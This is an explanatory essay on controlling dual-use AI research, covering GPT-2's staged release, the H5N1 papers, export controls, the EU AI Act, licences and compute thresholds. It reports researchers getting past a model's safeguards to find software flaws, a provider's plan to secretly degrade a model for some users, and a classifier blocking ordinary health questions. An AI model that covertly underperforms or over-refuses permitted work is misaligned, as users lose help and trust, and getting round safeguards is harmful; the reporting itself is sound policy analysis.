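Conferences have tried much lighter controls. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible social effects of their work, good and bad. The next year it introduced a checklist that prompts authors to think about harms, and it set up a board to review the ethics of submitted papers.

It is difficult to know whether the statements changed what researchers published, because a conference sees only finished submissions, not the projects that authors dropped or the details they cut. There are reasons to expect a small effect. Authors write the statement after finishing the research, often after posting the paper online, and they want the paper accepted. The Partnership on AI points out that few researchers have training in risk assessment, and that a published list of possible misuses might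 give criminals ideas. It suggests that authors could submit the discussion privately instead. That would keep the list from criminals, but it would also prevent other researchers from pointing out what the authors had missed.

A statement controls publication only if a reviewer can act on it. It may still be worth writing if it makes researchers think about misuse when they choose their next project.

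### GPT-2

The best-known attempt to withhold an AI system began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training code and the full dataset.

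OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model annoyed many machine-learning researchers. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics in language technology as largely negative. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The EFF, a digital-rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and objected to hints of danger without evidence. According to CSET, people who worked on AI policy mostly approved and were glad to see someone start setting norms for risky publications, even if this model was not especially risky. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that AI research can't progress sustainably unless researchers consider how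 people will misuse their models.

In May OpenAI announced that it would release the model in stages. The table shows the model's four sizes in parameters (weights) and the credibility scores that readers gave to text from the three largest in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

| Parameters | Public release | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | not given |
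| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

OpenAI used the time between releases for research, as it explains in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It gave four universities and institutes early access to the full model under a legal agreement, and published the agreement so that others could copy it. Researchers at Cornell studied how easily the model's text fooled people. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make the model produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

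Detection results were disappointing. OpenAI estimated in August that a working filter would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output. The gap matters because people wrote most online text at that time, and a filter that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not see every threat. It was more willing to release the largest model because that model was only slightly more convincing than the one already public. It also wanted to complete the process as a test case for other developers, even though bigger language models had come out since August.

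### The replications

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2. It found these conversations awkward because they involved other organisations' secret systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. OpenAI had some success in establishing a norm, as Hugging Face and the team behind Grover chose to stage their own releases in a similar way.

Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had copied the model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to the company and to other researchers. His copy turned out to be weaker than the original, but he explained in an *Addendum* that someone might still use it to build a better one more quickly, and that releasing it would undermine his argument for caution.

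Two master's students at Brown University released their own version of GPT-2 between OpenAI's August and November releases. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code for Grover and barely changed the settings. Like OpenAI, they trained their model on web pages that Reddit users had recommended. OpenAI had said little in its paper about how it cleaned the data and didn't answer the students' questions, so they guessed. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google provided it.

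Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, which it wasn't. They also agreed with Grover's developers that defenders needed large models to detect fakes. OpenAI's decision to keep its dataset private led Gokaslan and colleagues to create a free substitute that anyone could use. In 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

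Opinions stayed divided after the final release. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called the staged release "a useful experiment" in MIT Technology Review, while other researchers thought the copies had made it moot. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, discusses an essay by Jack Clark, who had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI. Clark compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20. That price probably fits the smallest size better than the largest.

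The GPT-2 case is weaker evidence than either side suggests. OpenAI's failure to find misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any, because GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous in the first place. A model almost as convincing as the largest was free to download from August, and nobody seems to have done much harm with it. The copies don't prove that withholding a model is always futile, since OpenAI had published a paper about GPT-2 and similar code was available elsewhere. Two students would also find it much harder to rebuild a model that costs a hundred million dollars to train.

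In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Serious research on a model's social effects usually takes at least weeks, and sometimes years. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who gets early access.

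### The bird flu papers

Biologists had already had a similar argument, with much more at stake. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whose members, up to 25 experts, advise on research that terrorists might misuse. The board can ask scientists to remove material from a paper but can't force them to.

In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity considered two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December the board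 recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

Leading flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of work. The next month a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In March the board read revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published the first in May and *Science* the second in June. The research pause lasted until January 2013.

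Wasil and colleagues credit the board and the pause with allowing time for new safety standards, which seems fair. But the board did not get the cuts it had asked for. Its plan required a system for sharing the methods with selected people, and nobody had built one. Selective sharing went better in 2012, when scientists discovered a new strain of bacteria that makes a lethal nerve toxin. They left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but gave it to colleagues who could work on an antitoxin. They knew whom to tell, and the group was small, whereas with H5N1, health officials in many countries had a claim to the information.

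The Dutch government went further than the American board could. It told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to a journal abroad would export sensitive know-how, so he needed a licence under European rules on dual-use goods. Those rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence. The export rule gave officials the power to block publication, at least for a few weeks. In the United States, such a power would raise the problem of prior restraint, a government order that stops speech in advance.

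### How AI companies decide now

Many AI companies have an approval process for papers, but they reveal little about how it works. Google DeepMind has had a committee meet every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. Conjecture, a small company, published its policy in 2022. It classes information as secret, private or public, and staff learn only what they need for their work.

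In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and now required researchers to get several approvals before publishing (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025). Some staff reportedly left because they could no longer publish. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers and contributes to the main conferences.

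There are conflicting accounts of how openly OpenAI publishes its research on extreme risks. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post based partly on conversations with employees, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company publishes most of this work. Steven Adler, a former employee, says that he met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Another former employee said that it was much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution. This is worrying for safety research, because outsiders could help to find the solution.

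Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely publishes research that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Two of its researchers described a much more permissive approach to safety work. One said the policy was to publish it even at a commercial cost, although teams also weigh the effort of writing it up. These are informal remarks by a few people, and the post that reports them labels parts of its analysis speculative.

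The trend towards secrecy has continued in 2026. In January, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that companies were keeping private research they might once have shared, which slows the spread of ideas between them. Governments have also become involved in staged release. In June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of concerns about hacking, and officials approved customers one at a time during a preview. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, welcomed the intervention but complained that the government had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2, and although the government made the choice for GPT-5.6, the company's customers had no clearer idea of the criteria.

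### Security or commercial advantage?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training method and data, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Both reasons may have been sincere, but outsiders can't tell whether either one alone would have led the company to withhold these details.

The content of withheld work is the best clue to why it was withheld. DeepMind held back a paper that found its Gemini model weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, according to ZDNet Korea's *"제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*. That finding would be useless to a criminal, so a security reason is hard to imagine. The motive is less clear for a second paper, on security flaws in OpenAI's products. DeepMind says that it gives companies time to fix such flaws before it publishes, which is ordinary good practice, but the newspaper's sources said that managers had worried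 about appearing to retaliate against a competitor.

The way a company withholds research can also suggest its motive. A company that fears misuse should warn the people who could build a defence, be able to say what would make publication safe, and release the harmless parts. A uniform six-month embargo looks more like an attempt to protect a commercial lead, because defences don't all take six months to build. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company with good intentions may have a clumsy policy.

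Safety research can have commercial value. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might want to be the only one with a safe product, or the first to comply when the law gets stricter. It might also hide a safety method that it finds too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it. The post cites interviews in which people at self-driving car companies described safety data as a competitive advantage. But the author thinks that most unpublished safety work has a more ordinary explanation, such as a lack of time to write it up.

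The most direct solution would be for an independent auditor to read the withheld work under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the stated reason is valid. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts. One person with experience of such reviews told Reuters that the details companies regard as trade secrets can be the ones a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

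Companies could extend OpenAI's modest rule about disclosing cuts to their own papers. If they kept a timestamped record of why they withheld each paper, an auditor could later check whether the reasons made sense. Employees could also help, but many at DeepMind have signed agreements not to criticise the company, according to *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian summary of *Washington Post* reporting. One who had signed doubted the agreement was enforceable and said its main purpose was to intimidate.

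### What a reviewer can't judge or contain

The main advantage of review is that it happens before publication. A company that withholds a paper today can still publish it next month, but it can't take back a paper that people have already read. This is a good reason to wait a little when reviewers are very unsure.

Review should not delay publication indefinitely, and reviewers will often be unsure of the risks. OpenAI had excellent access to GPT-2 and still overestimated how soon anyone would misuse it. Reviewers can also underestimate risks. The Partnership on AI imagines a company that publishes only the parts of a project it considers safe but misjudges which parts those are, so a student reconstructs the rest. Other dangers build up across many papers. Hagendorff gives the example of deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, which grew out of many small advances that a reviewer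 could reasonably have approved individually.

Secrets also leak. Wasil and colleagues suppose that each employee has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, independently of the others. The chance that n people all keep it is then 0.995 to the power n, so the chance of a leak is 92% with 500 people and about 39% with 100. (Wasil and colleagues give 60% for 100 people, which is actually the chance that nobody leaks.) Real employees don't act independently, but a company still has a better chance of keeping a secret if it tells fewer people. The drawback is that fewer people can then spot a mistake in the decision.

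The hardest problem for partial release is that a summary may give others enough to pursue the same work. Hagendorff uses Bostrom's term "idea hazard" for cases where just hearing that something is possible lets someone else pursue it. A research group that knows a method works can spend money on it with much less risk of failure, and it can ignore the approaches that the first group evidently didn't need. Wasil and colleagues cite research suggesting that the release of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, sped up the development of similar models, partly through publicity. The Brown students also knew from the start that a model of a certain size, trained on a certain kind of text, would write well.

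A thief who learned from the cipher paper only that an AI model had found a serious flaw in the cipher would know where to look. Leaving out the method would protect users only if the flaw were hard to find again, and it might not be for a thief with a similar model. The company might have to delay any announcement until engineers had replaced the cipher. Participants in the 2019 exercise preferred to consider such problems before a project starts, when researchers can still change its design and nobody has a finished result to leak.

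## Controlling intended applications: rules about use and users

A reviewer who withholds the cipher paper also keeps it from engineers who could repair the cipher. People who favour rules about use would rather leave the method unrestricted and forbid harmful uses of it.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A ban on growing dangerous germs or isolating toxins might have stopped a few poisoners, but it would also have stopped live vaccines and captopril.

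A rule about use has to name the forbidden uses, and someone has to be able to recognise them. The label "dual use" is too broad to help anyone decide which AI research to restrict. A law lecturer observes in *Google “Toaster Laser”* (2025), a collection of letters in Issues in Science and Technology, that even a toaster can have a military application.

### Flynn's argument about general-purpose software

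Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, separated general-purpose AI software from specialised tools. The general-purpose software consists of the free libraries and learning algorithms that programmers build on. Flynn compared it to a machinist's shop, where people make specialised tools such as a trained facial recognition system for the police.

Flynn expected export controls on general-purpose AI software to fail. Most of it was already free online, and the companies that wrote it would have had little reason to police copies. They wanted it to spread because outsiders improved it for free and new employees arrived knowing how to use it. He also thought controls would make the United States less attractive to foreign researchers, when immigrants made up more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers. Controls would also anger a research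 community that had already protested when OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

Flynn expected narrow AI tools to be easier to control. They are expensive to build, so their owners already try to prevent copying, and Flynn thought many AI researchers would welcome limits on selling surveillance systems to oppressive governments. Flynn also believed that existing rules covered most of these tools and needed only modest extensions. The paper recommended that governments concentrate on the machines that make AI chips.

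Flynn's point about free libraries has held up well. But Flynn also assumed that each trained tool could serve only "a single, narrow purpose", which was reasonable in early 2020 and is now wrong. The same model can draft a contract, explain a blood test and find security holes in a program. The leading models combine features of Flynn's two categories, because they are as general as the machinist's shop but their owners guard them as closely as any specialised product. A government can therefore restrict them more easily than Flynn's argument implies, at least when the developer keeps the weights. Restrictions are also likely to do more harm to legitimate users, because so many people rely on one model for unrelated work.

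### The satellite-image rule

A month before Flynn's paper came out, the US government introduced a narrow control of roughly the kind that Flynn thought workable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export certain image-analysis software to any country except Canada. It applied to software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI suited to pictures, to analyse satellite images and similar data. The software also had to do all four of these things:

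1. give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house;
2. adjust the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network on those examples, along with examples of other things;
4. use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

The definition combined a function, analysing satellite images, with a particular technique. An exporter could check the four features without knowing anything about the buyer, which is an advantage over a rule about intentions. But a program with only three of the features was outside the rule. A developer could have replaced the graphical interface with typed commands, or used a different type of network, and sold something just as good at finding tanks. A charity's program for counting flooded houses would have needed a licence if it had all four features.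 The buyer's purpose mattered only once someone applied for a licence, because officials decided each application on its merits.

The control was temporary because officials had put the software in a holding category that lasts one year. They could extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States asked other countries to adopt the same control. The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export lists. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. The bureau extended the control twice, to 6 January 2023.

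A further extension would have required a senior official to find that it served the national interest and the bureau to publish that finding. In June 2026, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the regulation that lists the software, still gave the 2023 date and recorded no later amendment. The special control therefore appears to have lapsed, although the ordinary catch-all rules still apply to the software.

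### What an exporter has to know

Those catch-all rules already cover a good deal of AI misuse, as Weinstein and Wolf explain in an analysis for CSET. Suppose an American company wants to send a copy of its model to an engineering firm abroad. Even if the model isn't on any control list, the company needs a licence if it knows that the firm will use the model, directly or indirectly, to develop, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or certain drones.

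The company "knows" of a forbidden use if there is a high probability of one, or if it deliberately avoided finding out. It also has to look for red flags and resolve them before it sends anything. If the firm says it designs farm machinery but wants the model tested on rocket guidance, the company should get a convincing explanation first.

If the government has information that a company lacks, the Bureau of Industry and Security can tell the company, orally or in writing, that a transaction could involve a forbidden use or user. Lawyers call this an "is informed" notice. The company then needs a licence for something it could otherwise have sent without one, and Weinstein and Wolf expect that the government would usually refuse the application.

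Some rules depend on who the customer is. The bureau keeps an Entity List of organisations that face special restrictions, and it added the Chinese chip company Cambricon for allegedly trying to acquire American products to support China's military modernisation. A list of names is easier to follow than a rule about purposes, but user-based rules can make ordinary academic contact risky. Another of the letters in Issues in Science and Technology describes a Norwegian professor arrested for letting Iranian doctoral students use a device classed as dual-use. The professor was acquitted, but Norway still tightened its controls on international collaboration.

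The broadest American rule applies to what people do, whatever tool they use. Citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States may not support the development of these weapons without permission, even with a foreign model or one that is free to download. "Support" includes making a shipment easier or performing a service that helps. If an American used a public model to help design a biological weapon abroad, it would be no defence that the model was public. Weinstein and Wolf think this rule suits AI well when officials can't write a clear technical threshold. In December 2022 Congress allowed the bureau to extend the rule to support for foreign military, security and intelligence services.

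These rules have large gaps. They mostly do not apply when nobody knows of a forbidden purpose and the government has given no warning. They also do not cover foreigners abroad who use foreign technology, or activity entirely within the United States that involves no foreigners.

### A model with no stated purpose

General-purpose models fall into the first gap, because a developer with millions of customers usually doesn't know what any one of them intends. Kolja Brockmann examined this problem in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, an arms control research institute in Stockholm. Under the international standards he describes, the catch-all rules cover weapons of mass destruction, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Items for other uses need a licence only if they are on a control list.

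A control list can cover an AI system without mentioning AI. Software is covered if it was specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use a listed item, such as a missile part. Technical information is covered if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled level of performance. A basic learning algorithm almost never meets the "required" test, since people use it for many other things.

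Brockmann suggests that officials look for signs of purpose in how developers built a model. Raw photographs reveal little about purpose, but if someone has collected pictures of armoured vehicles, labelled each type and trained a model to tell them apart, the purpose is fairly obvious. Many arms manufacturers prepare their own training data in this way, which makes their models easier to classify.

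This approach fails for a model that a company sells for general use and an army later adopts. The developer had no military purpose, so the training data shows no sign of one. Brockmann accepts that export rules can't cover every transfer of such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. He proposes that governments say which uses they consider most sensitive, such as fully autonomous weapons, and extend their military catch-all rules to more high-risk destinations and users. That would give exporters clearer instructions. However, a developer who posts weights online would still have no buyer to question.

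### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government applied an end-use rule to a general-purpose model. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either version.

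The law firm briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. One of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule about military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered all foreign nationals, including Canadians with no connection to intelligence work. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

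Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone, including Americans. Even if it had known who its customers were, it would have struggled to comply, because many of them had built the model into other products, and foreigners using those products might not have known which model they were using.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order added very little security, because a foreign hacker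 could have used another model.

On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. A customer with employees in Canada had sued but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The lawsuit therefore did not settle whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export.

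Flynn's prediction looks half right in this case. The government stopped access to a general-purpose model within hours, which it could never have done with free software. But it could not separate the dangerous users from the rest, so the restrictions affected everyone. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argued, while the restrictions were still in force, that they risked wasting a brief chance to fix weaknesses in American networks before adversaries had similar tools. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that officials could publish the technical limits that worry them, using the same holding category as the satellite software. Companies would then know whether their models were covered, but the control would apply to a model's abilities rather than its use.

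### The European Union's tiers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious law that regulates AI by use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The next tier covers high-risk uses, including hiring, marking exams, judging creditworthiness and many police tasks. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The rules for a third tier mainly require disclosure. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places no special duties on most other uses.

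Under the Act, a system's tier usually depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and advertising. A company could describe a hiring tool as a harmless text sorter. The law partly addresses this by transferring the provider's legal duties to any customer who puts a non-high-risk system to a high-risk use. General-purpose models have no single purpose to classify, so the Act gives their developers separate duties, and the strictest of these depend partly on training compute.

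The Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The group with the cipher paper could therefore build and study its model freely, but if it sold the model to a bank for checking loan applications, the high-risk rules would apply. Systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes are also exempt.

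The 2026 amendments kept this structure and mainly changed the timetable. They postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products such as machinery to August 2028. It will be some time before anyone can measure how well the high-risk tier works.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

A developer who gives away a model can attach conditions to it. The volunteers who released the language model BLOOM in 2022 used a licence that forbids listed harmful uses and requires anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same restrictions. Meta's licence for its Llama models has banned military uses. Such terms don't restrict most research and, like the terms of an API, give the developer grounds to sue anyone who breaks them.

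The little evidence on compliance is discouraging. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the army's leading research institute, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said that this broke its rules, but it could not take the model back. Soon afterwards the company allowed American defence agencies to use Llama, so the ban on military use now depended on who the user was.

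Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced how licences changed as programmers took models from Hugging Face and built them into software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5% of the cases they examined, the programmers had dropped restrictive terms and released their software under a more permissive licence. This doesn't mean that they misused the models, and many probably never read the terms. But the next user would see no restriction to follow.

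These licences probably influence large companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they have little effect on criminals or a foreign army.

### Limits enforced by the provider

A provider that keeps its model's weights private can also refuse individual requests. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the exchange for forbidden subjects. When a classifier detects one in an exchange with Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to a weaker model or blocks it.

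A classifier has access to a user's request but usually not to the reason for it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model blocked almost all biology questions, including many about ordinary health, because the company preferred blocking harmless questions to missing a dangerous one. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development because virology, toxicology and molecular design were still off limits. It was offering verified life scientists wider access to other models.

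Anthropic started with a rule about misuse, but because it could not see its users' intentions, it ended up blocking whole subjects and then making exceptions for people whose identity it had checked. The same thing happened with hacking. After the June order, Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Blocks on breaking ciphers raise the same problem. Supporters of use-based rules see it in bans on methods, and a private company can run into it as easily as a government.

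Another of Fable 5's limits caused a scandal because Anthropic planned to hide it. In the original system card, a 319-page safety document, the company said it would make the model less effective, without notifying users, when they used it to build the most advanced language models. For example, it might alter their requests. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

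Anthropic said it set the limit because it worried about speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards, and because its terms already prohibited using its models to build competing ones. It also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied that the company with the best model should be the one to stop using it for advanced AI research, while everyone else kept access.

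People can't easily test ways around a limit they don't know about, but a hidden limit also makes the model unreliable for honest users. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was hard, the model was weak or the company had interfered, and so might publish a wrong result. Outsiders also can't check whether the provider is applying the rule fairly, which matters a great deal when the rule protects the provider from competitors.

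Anthropic apologised within days and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), these requests now go to an older model and the user is told, while programmers using the API get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, so it had conceded the argument about secrecy but not the one about competition.

Providers can also come into conflict with powerful customers. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US Department of War full access to its models because it objected to terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which limited defence contractors' use of its products. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in June the dispute was still heading for federal court.

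### A drug-discovery model, reversed

Everything so far assumes that someone can tell a good purpose from a bad one. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, described how little may separate the two. Some of them worked at a small American company that used AI to design medicines. Its software proposed new molecules and scored them, with a higher score for molecules likely to have a useful effect on the body and a penalty for those likely to be poisonous. In simplified form:

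- normal score = predicted effect − predicted toxicity
- reversed score = predicted effect + predicted toxicity

For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers reversed the penalty so that the software rewarded toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them. They wrote that they had been naive about misuse, after decades of thinking of their work only as a way to improve health.

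This company would have satisfied a rule based on intended application at every stage. It had a legitimate business, its staff meant well, and its software was designed to avoid toxic molecules. Even the experiment was intended as a warning. A malicious employee could have made the same change on the company's own computers, where no outside provider would have seen it. Intentions can also change after an official has approved a licence, without any outward change in the software.

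Controlling the method would not have been much better. Drug designers predict toxicity to avoid it, so banning toxicity models would make medicines more dangerous. Restricting access to the finished software might help, but the researchers had used public data and open-source tools to build theirs, so other competent groups could build something similar.

Supporters of use-based rules can also reply that nobody was hurt. The experiment produced only a list of predictions, some of them probably wrong. To harm anyone, a person would still have to identify molecules that worked, get the ingredients, make the poison and release it. Each of those steps is harder to hide than a changed sign in a program, and suppliers and police can watch for them. Proving that someone made a nerve agent is also much easier than proving what a programmer intended.

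The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, already restricts chemicals according to their intended use. It lists chemicals for inspectors to monitor, but it bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or holds for a forbidden purpose. Making a newly invented molecule as a weapon would therefore be illegal even though the molecule was on no list. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also leaves chemists free to study poisons for medical reasons.

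Liability works best against people who have something to lose and whom a court can reach. A company that uses a hiring tool illegally can pay a fine and compensate the applicants it rejected, and a bank may recover money from the thief who broke its cipher. A fine or a prison sentence is much less useful against a foreign government or someone willing to die in an attack, and it comes too late to protect the victims.

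## Controlling technical features: compute, capabilities, data and techniques

Supporters of technical controls would restrict the technology itself, because inspectors can measure its technical features before anyone reveals a purpose or causes harm. For example, a test of the drug-discovery company's software would have shown how well it predicted toxicity, even though nobody at the company meant any harm. SIPRI suggests adding sensitive AI technologies such as facial recognition to international export lists, with technical parameters for the software and data, so that exporters would have specific criteria to check.

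It is hard to find a technical feature that officials can measure and that also indicates the level of danger. Most proposals use the amount of computing used to develop a model, its tested abilities, its training data, or the research techniques that improve models.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

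C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and about 42 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

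6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 operations.

Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and estimates of their training compute include only that fraction in the parameter count.

An outsider who knows neither number can estimate the total from the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data, which suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second. Over 95 days, the chips would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations if they averaged a third of that speed, or about 3 × 10^25 if they averaged half.

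Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, and because small groups can't afford enough to reach the thresholds. Four American and European rules have used them.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it requires above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
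| US export rule on model weights (January 2025) | 10^26 | A licence to send unpublished weights to most countries | The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Transparency reports and incident reports, plus a published safety framework from large developers | In force since January 2026 |

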